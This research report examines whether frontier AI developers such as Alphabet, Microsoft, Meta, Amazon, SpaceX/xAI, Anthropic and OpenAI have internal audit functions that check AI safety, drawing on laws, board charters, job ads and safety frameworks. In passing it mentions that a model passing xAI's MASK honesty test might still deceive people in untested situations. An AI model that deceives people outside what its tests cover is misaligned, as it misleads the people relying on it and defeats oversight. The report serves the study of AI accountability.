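New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The March 2026 amendments replaced most of the original text with provisions modelled on SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that covers much the same subjects as the one California requires, including internal governance and the use of third parties. The amended text doesn't require an internal audit function either. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

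The larger difference from California is that New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that oversees frontier developers and can make rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, which routinely have internal audit. It might ask developers for more detail about how they check themselves, but this is speculation, since no such rules exist.

### Other laws

Congress has passed no comparable law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* identifies the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Japan as the places that have legislated on systemic-risk assessment in any depth. South Korea's framework act, in force since January 2026, requires risk management and risk assessment but doesn't prescribe an internal audit function. Across the jurisdictions in the paper, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on systemic-risk assessment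 require the company to share the results with a named authority.

Some laws require audits of things other than AI safety. China requires companies to audit how they handle personal data and lets their own staff do it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an annual outside audit and a compliance function that is independent of operations and can report directly to the board. Google, Meta, Microsoft and X run services that the Act covers. The Act's audits concern duties such as limiting the spread of illegal content, so they wouldn't show whether anyone independent had checked a new model's dangerous-capability tests.

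### From duty to fact

Suppose a large private developer with no internal audit function sells its models in Europe and California. Its board gives the assurance role under Measure 8.1 to a sub-committee of outside directors. The sub-committee hires a consultancy once a year to examine the safety tests, and two compliance officers follow up the findings. The developer tells the AI Office that this is "equivalent" to internal audit. In its public framework, it writes only that it has assigned clear responsibilities and that its legal team reviews compliance.

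The developer would plausibly comply with both texts. An outsider would be wrong to infer from its signature that it had internal audit, or from the public framework that nobody gave the board assurance.

Signing the Code is still some evidence that a company has internal audit of safety. A company that wants the presumption of compliance needs an internal audit function or something like it, and if it already has an audit team, the cheapest choice is to extend that team's work to safety. This reasoning fits Microsoft, Google and Amazon better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which had less reason to build an audit team while they were private. For all five, signing is stronger evidence that someone inside the company checks safety for the board than that this person is an internal auditor.

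## What listed parent companies disclose about their internal audit teams

Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX name an internal audit function in public documents, although Nasdaq, where their shares trade, doesn't require one. SpaceX is included because it acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX went public on June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

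The documents give much less detail about what the auditors examine. The audit committee charters of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX don't list tests for dangerous capabilities or release decisions among the subjects internal audit covers.

### How the companies describe the function

Most of the evidence comes from audit committee charters, which set out the directors' duties, and proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before the annual vote. Internal audit has its own charter, but companies seldom publish it. Outsiders can therefore see how the board supervises the internal auditors but have to guess at much of what the auditors do.

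Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, last revised in October 2025, refers to an internal audit department with an annual plan. Amazon's *Audit Committee Charter* refers to a "senior internal audit executive", and Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) refers to a "senior employee in charge of the internal audit function". Microsoft says in its annual report for the year to June 2025 that its internal auditors have "full and free access" to the board's Audit Committee. There is little reason to doubt these statements, since investors could sue if they were false.

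The evidence for SpaceX is a little weaker. SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026) took effect on June 11, 2026, the day before the company listed. The charter provides for meetings with a "head of internal audit", but a company can adopt such a charter before filling the post.

The annual reports that Hong Kong's code requires from Z.ai and MiniMax should show whether they have an internal audit function, but the code doesn't require the companies to disclose whether their auditors examine AI safety.

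### Whom the auditors answer to

The four charters come closer to the IIA's standards on private meetings with the chief audit executive than on the appointment.

The chair of Alphabet's Audit Committee meets separately with the internal auditing executive at least once a quarter. The committees at Meta, Amazon and SpaceX hold such meetings "periodically". An auditor who thought executives were hiding a finding would have a regular chance to raise this at these meetings.

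The charters' wording on appointing the chief auditor is weaker than the standards. The committees at Alphabet and Amazon "review" the appointment, and Meta's committee reviews "any process of appointment and/or replacement". SpaceX's charter doesn't mention it. A committee that objected to a candidate could probably block the appointment, but none of these charters clearly prohibits an executive from choosing the chief auditor and informing the directors afterwards. The companies may have stricter rules in unpublished documents.

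The charters of Alphabet and Meta also describe internal audit's reports as reports to management. Each company's committee reviews the significant reports or the significant issues in them, but the charters don't specify who decides what is significant. The wording for Amazon's committee, which reviews "all significant internal audit reports", doesn't specify this either.

The Org's *Julia Charter*, a profile on a website that publishes company organisation charts, says that Microsoft's Chief Audit and Risk Executive reports to the Audit Committee. This is the clearest description of a reporting line for any of the five companies, but it comes from a third party. The profile also says that her team manages global risk and compliance. If so, the board would need someone outside her team to check that work.

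Reporting to the board also protects auditors less when the chief executive controls the board. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft of its prospectus, says that Elon Musk can decide the election of directors and that the company will rely on Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies. SpaceX must still have an independent audit committee, but Musk's votes decide whether its members keep their seats, as Mark Zuckerberg's do at Meta.

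### What the auditors may examine

None of the charters limits internal audit to the accounts, and some of the wording suggests a wider role. Amazon's committee discusses the company's risk management policies, "including business continuity and operational risks", with the senior internal audit executive. Meta's directors receive regular reports from internal audit and other sources on key risks and the company's plans to limit them, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Microsoft's sentence about access to the Audit Committee appears in a narrower context, a statement about the financial accounts that describes the meetings as covering internal controls and financial reporting.

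The charters don't mention auditing AI, but that is weak evidence that the auditors don't examine it. Such charters rarely list subjects for internal audit, and these don't mention auditing payroll or data centres either.

The annual audit plan would show whether internal audit covers AI safety. Alphabet's committee oversees the plan, and SpaceX's committee reviews it with the head of internal audit. Directors at both companies should therefore know whether the auditors intend to examine AI safety this year. Neither charter requires the company to publish the plan, and companies generally keep such plans confidential, partly because they reveal where the company suspects weaknesses.

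### Which committee oversees AI

If one committee oversees both internal audit and AI risk, its members can ask the auditors to check what executives tell them about AI. If different committees oversee them, the directors who review the audit plan aren't the ones responsible for AI, so it's more likely that nobody will ask for an audit of AI safety. Such an audit is still possible, because committees can share information and many boards let every director attend every meeting.

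| Company | Oversees internal audit | Oversees AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Audit Committee | Full board, with help from the Risk and Compliance Committee "as needed" |
| Microsoft | Audit Committee | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, as of 2024 |
| Meta | Audit & Privacy Committee | The same committee, for product compliance |
| Amazon | Audit Committee | Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee |
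| SpaceX | Audit Committee | The same committee |

Amazon spreads oversight most widely across board committees. According to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee oversees risks from "responsible AI development and AI governance", along with sustainability and the supply chain. A Security Committee oversees the protection of data and systems, which presumably includes preventing the theft of model weights. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, sits on the nominating committee, not the Audit Committee.

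The charter of Amazon's nominating committee leaves "compliance and controls matters" to the Audit Committee, which hears from internal audit. If Amazon treats adherence to its own safety framework as a controls matter, the Audit Committee would be responsible for the framework. It is unclear from the charter whether Amazon does.

Meta, by contrast, combined board oversight of internal audit and AI in June 2025, when a new Audit & Privacy Committee replaced two separate committees. Meta's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024) had covered internal audit, while its *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) had covered "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation".

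The new committee's remit for AI may be narrower than the old one. It oversees "product compliance", including for generative AI, but no longer mentions development. Checking that a product complies with the law does not settle whether a model is too dangerous to build, which Meta's board might consider a matter of strategy. Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) makes another committee responsible for weighing the company's growth plans against its risks, but mentions neither AI nor internal audit. John Arnold is the only director on both committees.

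SpaceX discloses the closest connection between internal audit and AI risk. Its Audit Committee oversees the company's risk management, "including data privacy, data security and artificial intelligence", and reviews internal audit's plan, resources and results. The committee could easily ask the auditors to examine how xAI tests its Grok models.

However, in SpaceX's charter AI comes at the end of a list that also includes information technology and cybersecurity. The same wording would suit a bank whose staff use chatbots. It could equally refer to the risk that an engineer pastes rocket designs into an AI tool or the risk that Grok helps someone make a weapon. The charter doesn't mention xAI, and investors have complained that SpaceX discloses too little about xAI. Bloomberg Government reports that one shareholder group wrote to the SEC because the prospectus didn't mention that many of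 xAI's co-founders had left.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models. It is an ordinary part of Google, which Alphabet owns, and has no listed shares or public audit committee of its own. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

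Alphabet's internal auditors almost certainly have the authority to examine it. Under its charter, the Audit Committee may investigate any matter with "full access to all Alphabet books, records, facilities and employees", with no exception for research laboratories. The clause gives this access to the directors rather than the auditors, but it would be odd for a board to deny its own audit team the access it has itself.

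It is much less clear that the auditors have used this authority to check safety work. The Audit Committee's charter doesn't mention DeepMind or AI. It assigns the committee risks related to financial matters and "operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, business continuity, and capacity". Auditors examining DeepMind under those headings would more naturally check whether Google has enough chips to run Gemini than whether the tests for biological weapons risks were adequate. But the committee's general purpose includes reviewing "major risk exposures", so the charter doesn't rule out safety.

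Alphabet moved much of its other risk oversight to a new Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee's charter (*Risk and Compliance Committee*) doesn't mention internal audit. Under the charter, the committee receives reports from management and does not provide "any expert or special assurance" about legal compliance. It also isn't responsible for risks that the full board oversees directly. Alphabet describes AI as a subject for the full board, so the charter alone might leave AI without a committee to oversee it.

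Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) records an attempt by shareholders to change this. A Canadian church pension plan and other investors asked the board to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of AI, including how Alphabet carries out its own AI policies. They mainly wanted to protect human rights, and complained that Alphabet had just removed human rights from the committees' charters. Their amendment would also have made the directors who oversee internal audit's annual plan responsible for overseeing AI.

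The board opposed the proposal, saying that all directors regularly discuss AI strategy, that the Risk and Compliance Committee deals with AI risks "as needed", and that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held about 53% of the votes, enough to defeat the proposal.

The board's reply is better evidence than the charters of what internal audit covers. The board wanted to persuade investors that Alphabet already supervises AI properly, and it cited senior management, AI governance teams, three committees, the directors' technical expertise, the company's AI Principles and its published model reports. It didn't mention internal audit. If the auditors had reviewed DeepMind's safety tests, the board would have had good reason to say so. The omission makes it somewhat less likely that internal audit regularly reviews DeepMind's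 safety work, but it isn't conclusive, because the investors had asked which directors oversee AI, not who audits it.

The split between Alphabet's Audit Committee and its Risk and Compliance Committee may matter less than it appears to, because the same three directors sit on both and Roger Ferguson chairs both. Suppose internal auditors found that DeepMind had released a model before finishing a test its safety framework required. They would report this to management, and Ferguson, as Audit Committee chair, could hear of it at his next quarterly meeting with the head of internal audit. He could then raise it in the Risk and Compliance Committee. At Amazon, one set of directors would have to pass the finding to another. At either company, auditors would find the problem only if someone had decided to audit the test.

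### Alphabet's settlement and Meta's privacy order

Legal pressure has led both Alphabet and Meta to check themselves on non-financial matters. The pressure did not come from AI safety in either case, and the new checks mostly do not go through internal audit.

In 2021 pension funds sued Alphabet's directors and executives, accusing them of exposing the company to heavy liability under competition law. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. The settlement required a board committee on risk and compliance, a group of senior vice presidents to handle regulatory issues and report to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a working-level committee of product managers and compliance specialists. Alphabet must keep these reforms for at least four years.

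The second and third of these bodies are made up of people who answer to management, so they are not internal audit. The board committee oversees management but depends on management's reports. Alphabet's chair writes in his letter to shareholders that the Audit Committee had "traditionally overseen the company's risk areas" before the new committee took on regulatory and operational risk. The reform therefore increased oversight of legal risk but moved that risk away from the committee that supervises internal audit.

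The investors behind the 2026 proposal cite a recent settlement, apparently this one, as a warning about weak AI governance. That overstates its relevance, since the case was about competition. But the compliance programme could now cover AI safety, because under California's SB 53 a skipped test at DeepMind could break the law as well as company policy. Alphabet's compliance staff would have a reason to look for such breaches, though nothing in the new committee's charter shows that they do.

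In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Meta, then called Facebook, of deceiving users about their control over their personal data. Meta paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a 20-year order that took effect in April 2020. The order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch. It also requires an outside assessor to test the whole privacy programme every two years without relying mainly on management's word.

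Meta's current committee charter shows how much independence the order created:

- **The compliance officers.** The committee approves or rejects management's choice of the employees who run the privacy programme. Only a majority of the committee can remove them.
- **The assessor.** The same protection applies to the outside assessor, who also meets with the committee every quarter without management present.
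- **The findings.** After each two-year assessment, the committee discusses the results with the assessor and then reviews management's plans to fix any problems.

On paper, the privacy assessor has more protection than Meta's head of internal audit, whose appointment the committee only reviews. When the FTC proposed to tighten the order in 2023, it cited gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found.

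The same directors oversee generative AI, but it has no equivalent arrangement. The charter requires them to review the company's legal compliance programme with management at least once a year, but it doesn't provide for an AI assessor, a protected AI compliance officer or private meetings about AI. The privacy order covers AI products only where they use personal information. For example, a chatbot that remembers users' health problems would need a privacy review before launch, but the review wouldn't have to cover whether the chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen.

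The order shows that Meta can run a check that is independent of management and covers thousands of product decisions when a regulator requires it, but it isn't evidence that Meta runs one for AI safety.

### Statements that internal audit reviews AI

Among these five companies, the clearest direct statement is in Microsoft's safety framework, which mentions internal audit as part of the governance around the framework. Other material that looks relevant is weak evidence on the three questions.

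Meta's *Internal Audit Manager* advertisement on CareerBuilder confirms that the company recruits internal auditors. The website probably generated the advertisement's list of skills automatically, since it includes genetics and physics. The list also includes auditing information systems, internet security, product engineering and "emerging technology", which is weak evidence that the team does more than check the accounts and could examine the systems around an AI model. The list doesn't show whether the auditors have looked at a dangerous-capability test or how independent the team is.

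Companies' reports on responsible AI describe a lot of internal checking, but teams other than internal audit do most of it. Alphabet says in its proxy statement, citing its February 2026 report, that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. A red team attacks its own company's products to find their weaknesses. This is useful safety work, and a good internal auditor would want to know who chose the exercises and what happened to the results. But the statement describes only the tests and does not indicate that the testers report to the board independently of management.

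Certificates can be more misleading because they involve something called an internal audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a certified organisation to audit its AI management system internally at planned intervals. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft hold such certificates for some of their AI services. Someone at each company must therefore audit how it manages AI in those services, which is more than we can learn from most of the charters.

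The standard requires auditors to be objective and impartial, but it lets a company use compliance staff or consultants, and it has the auditors report to "relevant managers", not the board. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that someone checks AI processes, but poor evidence that a corporate internal audit function does. The certificate also covers named services, such as a platform through which customers use AI models, and may not cover the decision to release a new frontier model.

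## What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed on the way to the stock market

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and OpenAI is still private. Both advertised for internal auditors earlier that year, so it is no longer accurate to say that either company has no internal audit. Most of the advertised work concerns financial controls, compliance or computer security. One OpenAI advertisement comes closer to AI safety, but it doesn't mention dangerous-capability tests or decisions to release models.

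### Where the two listings stand

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document a company must file with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. SEC staff review such drafts in private, but the company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic's filing became public on October 26, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

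OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on June 8. It said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans are probably easier to carry out as a private company (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027 while its chief executive, Sam Altman, held out for a $1 trillion valuation. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the filing, and its shares are not trading.

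OpenAI's draft may well describe an audit committee and an internal audit function, but only SEC staff and the company's advisers can read it. Once the filing is public, outsiders may have little time to study it before OpenAI lists, since Anthropic's shares started trading 24 days after its filing became public. They should look for the audit committee's duties and for any warning of a material weakness, a flaw in financial controls that could let a large error in the accounts go unnoticed. Auditors at a company with a material weakness would probably be busy with the accounts for a year or two.

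### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as "controlled" under Nasdaq's rules. Like SpaceX, it must still have an audit committee.

According to the filing, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic set up the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Two of the co-founders sit on the board: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs it.

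On paper, this protects internal auditors better than the arrangements at Meta and SpaceX, where the chief executive's votes decide who sits on the board. If Anthropic's auditors found that executives had played down a worrying test result, most of the directors who received the report would owe their seats to the Trust. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary based on a close reading of the filing, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

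The listing will also require Anthropic's management to assess its financial controls. The first assessment is due in early 2028 if the company's financial year ends on December 31, as its quarterly results suggest. Anthropic did not tick the box for an "emerging growth company", and it ticked the one for a "non-accelerated filer" only because it was new to public reporting. Under the current rules, it would become a large accelerated filer at the end of 2027 and would also need its external auditor's opinion on the controls, unless the SEC approves its proposal to exempt new companies.

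Anthropic has about 13 months from its first day of trading to get its financial controls working, so its internal auditors will probably start with the accounts.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust learns about safety

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who served as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust is a group of experts who gain, over time, the power to elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic announced that in April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Kingston, a business ethicist, quotes the company's statement that the Trust's appointees then made up a majority of the board.

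The trustees receive information about safety from Anthropic, which briefs them regularly and consults them on changes to its safety framework. It has also sent them its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. The trustees can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewer.

This is more than most shareholders learn about a company's safety work, and the trustees are well placed to understand it. Anthropic lists AI safety, national security and public policy among their fields. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models, as Anthropic noted when it announced his appointment.

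But trustees who read reports are not doing an audit. Suppose Anthropic's testers planned ten days of experiments on whether a new model could help someone produce a pathogen, ran out of time after six, and wrote that the model fell short of the danger threshold. The trustees would read the conclusion and might ask sensible questions about it, but they would learn about the missing four days only if someone told them, in the report or otherwise. An internal auditor would compare the test plan with the computer logs, find the gap, and ask who had agreed to stop early.

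The Trust is also in the wrong position to serve as internal audit, because internal auditors work for the board and the Trust chooses most of the board. If Anthropic's auditors examined safety, the trustees could use the findings to judge whether the directors they chose were supervising the executives properly. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view by a different argument, writing that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

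The power to ask for an outside review comes closest to assurance. A reviewer approved by the trustees could check a risk report against the evidence behind it, and the executives would not have sole control over choosing the reviewer. But this would still be a third-party audit of particular reports, with no standing mandate to examine matters they leave out. The Trust could widen coverage indirectly by electing directors who insist that the audit plan include safety.

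### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models, and each has its own board of directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. The Foundation says the committee oversees safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", including the company. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined it in September 2026.

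Much of the committee's formal position comes from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on October 27, 2025. OpenAI needed Bonta not to oppose its restructuring plan, so it accepted conditions. Under the memorandum, the committee can require the company to add safeguards and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

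Internal auditors can tell the board that a release decision was badly made, but they can't block the release. The committee's power to block releases is also a reason not to treat it as an audit function, because the IIA's rule against vouching for one's own decisions would apply to it. If the committee let a release go ahead based on incomplete tests, someone else would have to examine how that happened.

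The committee's information comes mostly from the company's executives. Kolter is not a director of the company, but the memorandum lets him observe its board meetings and see the information about safety decisions that its directors receive. OpenAI had already said in September 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee would get regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. These rights are useful, but seeing what the directors see doesn't help much when the directors have received an incomplete account.

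It is less clear whether the committee has staff who could check that account. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website published about a year after the memorandum, says that the Foundation must properly staff and resource the committee, and that outside watchdogs have questioned whether it has done so. It adds that a coalition called Not For Private Gain raised doubts in November 2025 about relying on a handful of part-time directors. The critics opposed much of the restructuring, but their worry about part-time directors applies to any board committee. Kolter also works for a university, and nobody working part-time can read the test logs for every model that OpenAI releases.

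The Foundation's duty to provide staff also doesn't require it to provide auditors. It could meet that duty by hiring a lawyer and two researchers to prepare the committee's meetings. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any auditors who work for the committee, so it would be a mistake to count the committee as internal audit, though this doesn't mean its members have no help.

### Anthropic's audit team

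Job advertisements are better evidence of internal audit at the two companies than their governance announcements, because to hire a good auditor, a company has to describe the team and the work. Anthropic's *Head of IT SOX* (2026), posted on January 13, places the job in its "Internal Audit SOX team" (SOX is short for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act). The new hire would report to the Head of Internal Audit and keep the board and its Audit Committee informed about the work. Anthropic therefore had a head of internal audit, or was about to appoint one, ten months before it listed.

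The advertisement disappeared from one job site in May. Anthropic's *Senior Manager, IT SOX*, from early September, advertises a job under the Head of IT SOX, so the company had probably filled the senior post by then. Anthropic's *Head of Business Controls*, from about the same time, advertises a job running the financial side of the same programme, also in the Internal Audit team. Three advertisements over eight months are strong evidence that Anthropic has an internal audit function, though a single one might describe a team that was only planned.

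The work is financial. The Head of IT SOX looks after the controls on computer systems that feed the accounts. The Head of Business Controls leads financial audits, and Anthropic wants someone who knows American accounting rules well. Neither description suggests that the auditors would look at how Anthropic tests its models.

The work overlaps somewhat with security. Anthropic says it would welcome experience with GitHub, a service where engineers store and review code, and the job includes helping the company meet SEC disclosure rules on cyber risk. In another advertisement from September, for a post in its security team, Anthropic describes setting requirements for computer controls "in partnership with Internal Audit". Auditors who had learned how Anthropic controls access to its billing code could later apply the same skills to model weights, but so far the stated purpose of this work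 is reliable accounts.

The Head of IT SOX advertisement also raises a question about independence, because the person hired would design and implement controls and then test them. This conflicts with the IIA's 12-month rule on objectivity. Companies preparing to list often combine these jobs because they have few people who understand the law. Anthropic can fix the problem by giving the tests to someone else, but until it does, its Internal Audit team is doing some of management's work.

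The advertisements don't describe the reporting line of the team's head, so it's unclear how independent that person is. Regular contact with the Audit Committee is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the committee appoints the head of internal audit or meets that person without executives present. It's also unclear from earlier announcements who would supervise the auditors. When Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, to its board in February 2026, it didn't announce any committee roles for him, according to CMOtech US.

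Other jobs at Anthropic sound like internal audit but aren't. Anthropic's *Audit and Compliance* (2024) advertised a job in the compliance team obtaining security certificates, including the approval that cloud services need before US government agencies can use them.

By early May 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead* to test controls across its privacy, regulatory and corporate compliance programmes. The role reports to the Head of Integrity & Compliance, which makes it second-line work. Since California's SB 53 made Anthropic's safety framework a legal obligation, the "regulatory" programme could easily come to include checks on whether staff follow the framework, although the advertisement doesn't mention this. It does list Internal Audit among the teams that would receive the compliance reports, so Anthropic evidently treats the two functions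 as separate. If its internal auditors ever examined safety, these reports would be a natural starting point.

### OpenAI's audit team

OpenAI's internal audit function seems to be younger. In the summer of 2026, the company advertised three senior posts in its OpenAI Audit Team and told candidates they would help build internal audit "from the ground up". That phrase is common in job advertisements, but OpenAI also calls the team "a new audit function" and says candidates won't inherit a traditional one. The first two advertisements, *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* and *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, were online by the end of July, and the third, *Finance & Operations Audit Leader*, by August 5.

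| Post | Main subjects | Experience sought | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity & Technology | Security, cloud systems, software development, data and AI | At least 12 to 15 years | $342,000–$380,000 |
| Operations & Compliance | Financial and business processes, compliance with regulations, suppliers | At least 10 to 12 years | $266,000–$295,000 |
| Finance & Operations | Accounts, tax, fraud investigations, business operations | At least 10 to 12 years | $266,000–$295,000 |

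The technology auditor would earn almost 30% more than the other two, although OpenAI isn't asking for experience with dangerous-capability tests.

Of the audit jobs that the two companies advertised, the technology post comes closest to AI safety. Its duties include overseeing "emerging AI risks", with examples such as model governance, responsible AI, monitoring and human oversight. An auditor with these duties could reasonably ask who approved a model's release and whether anyone ignored a warning.

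The same words could also describe much more ordinary work. Banks use "model governance" for checks on the formulas that decide who gets a loan, and an auditor at almost any large company might now review how staff use chatbots. The rest of the advertisement suggests a focus on computer security. The auditor would examine access rights, system logs, code repositories and the monitoring of attacks, and OpenAI wants someone who knows several such fields well. These checks would help protect model weights from theft and show whether the company could notice misuse. In terms of the three layers that Gomez and colleagues describe, the advertisement is good evidence that OpenAI intends to audit the systems around its models, weaker evidence that the auditors will examine how executives decide on releases, and very weak evidence that they will check the capability tests themselves.

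The Operations & Compliance post might involve safety in another way. Its holder would audit OpenAI's compliance with regulations, which in California now cover the company's published safety framework. A risk-based audit plan could therefore include checking whether staff had followed the framework. However, the advertisement lists tax, payroll and procurement but not safety. Its mentions of AI are mostly about using AI in the company's own finance, operations and compliance work.

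All of this is evidence of what OpenAI wants its auditors to do. The team was still looking for its leaders in August, so it may not have completed many audits by December, on safety or any other subject.

The timing helps explain why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 doesn't mention internal audit, since OpenAI may not have had a working internal audit function at that point. The omission is therefore weak evidence about whether internal audit will cover safety once the team is in place. A future version of the framework will be better evidence.

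OpenAI had people working on controls long before the summer of 2026. In 2024 it advertised for a head of internal controls, who would report on the state of those controls to senior management, the chief financial officer, the board and the board's audit committee. Such a person helps run the controls for management, so the post isn't evidence of internal audit. According to OpenAI's job advert *Senior Manager, Financial Risk Management*, the Internal Controls function sits inside a finance department that manages risk. The job in *GRC Program Manager, Audit & Controls* isn't evidence of internal audit either, despite its title, because it is in the security department and helps OpenAI prove that its security and privacy measures work.

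OpenAI lists the three internal audit jobs under Finance too. This is only weak evidence against independence, since chief audit executives often report to a manager on administrative matters. All three advertisements describe the team as "an independent assurance provider" that will preserve its independence from management and support reporting to the board. They don't say who appoints the team's head or who that person reports to.

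They also don't say which board they mean, and at OpenAI this could determine whether the directors who most need the findings of a safety audit receive them. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation's board has 11 members, and all but two, Kolter and Christiano, are also directors of the company. Both sit on the Safety and Security Committee, Kolter as its chair and Christiano as its newest safety specialist. If the auditors report to the company's board, as they would at most listed companies, neither would have a vote there on what the auditors examine. Both can attend that board's meetings as observers, and their colleagues could pass the findings on. It would be more reliable for the head of internal audit to report directly to the committee, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced such an arrangement.

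## What the published safety frameworks say about internal audit and compliance review

By December 2025, twelve frontier developers had published a safety framework, but only Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised internal audit in theirs. Both promises give few details. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review, but doesn't assign the internal ones to its audit team. Most of the others rely on executives, or on committees and lawyers who answer to them.

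### Twelve frameworks that keep changing

Most of the frameworks stem from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to publish how they would assess and limit severe risks. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies, none of them Chinese, that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, G42, Cohere, Naver and Magic.

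METR found that all twelve frameworks address accountability, but it counts any intended internal or external oversight, which could be a committee of executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked specifically for internal audit and gave seven of the twelve no credit for it: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. The paper also cautions that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. A developer might have an internal audit that its framework doesn't mention, or might not carry out one that it promised.

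Several of these frameworks have changed since the 2025 findings. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, Microsoft revised its framework in February, and OpenAI added a second framework in May. California's SB 53 has also given Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI a reason to rewrite theirs, so those findings may be out of date for these four companies.

### Checking procedure and checking effectiveness

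A reviewer can check whether staff followed a safety framework or whether following it keeps the risk low. A company could pass either check and fail the other.

Under the February 2026 version of its framework, Microsoft tests its most advanced models at least every six months for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, that could be early signs of dangerous abilities. It uses only benchmarks that are still hard, which typically means the best models score below 70%. A reviewer could check the test dates and scores from company records in an afternoon.

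Checking effectiveness would take much longer. The reviewer might pick some models that Microsoft had cleared based on their benchmark scores and have specialists test whether those models could help someone make a weapon. If one of them could, the benchmarks would be a poor early warning, even if staff had run them on time. Microsoft accepts that its benchmarks are indirect and plans to move towards testing for dangerous abilities directly.

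Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model can be released only if it lies less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the results can check this, but a model that passes might still deceive people in situations the test doesn't cover.

Procedural checks still matter, since even good tests are useless if staff skip them, but some problems are much easier to find this way than others. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A reviewer could find the delay by comparing dates, but would need to know how to test models to find the weak evaluations.

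The wording of a framework also limits what a reviewer can check. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. xAI, for example, describes the procedures in its framework as ones it "may utilize". Internal auditors can't report a breach of a rule that leaves everything to management's judgement. They could still tell the board that the rule is too vague to audit, and that might be more useful than reporting a breach.

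### Microsoft and G42 promise internal audit

Microsoft says in its February 2025 framework that the framework is subject to the company's corporate governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". This is the clearest link between internal audit and AI safety in the twelve frameworks, because it names internal audit and applies it to the safety framework itself.

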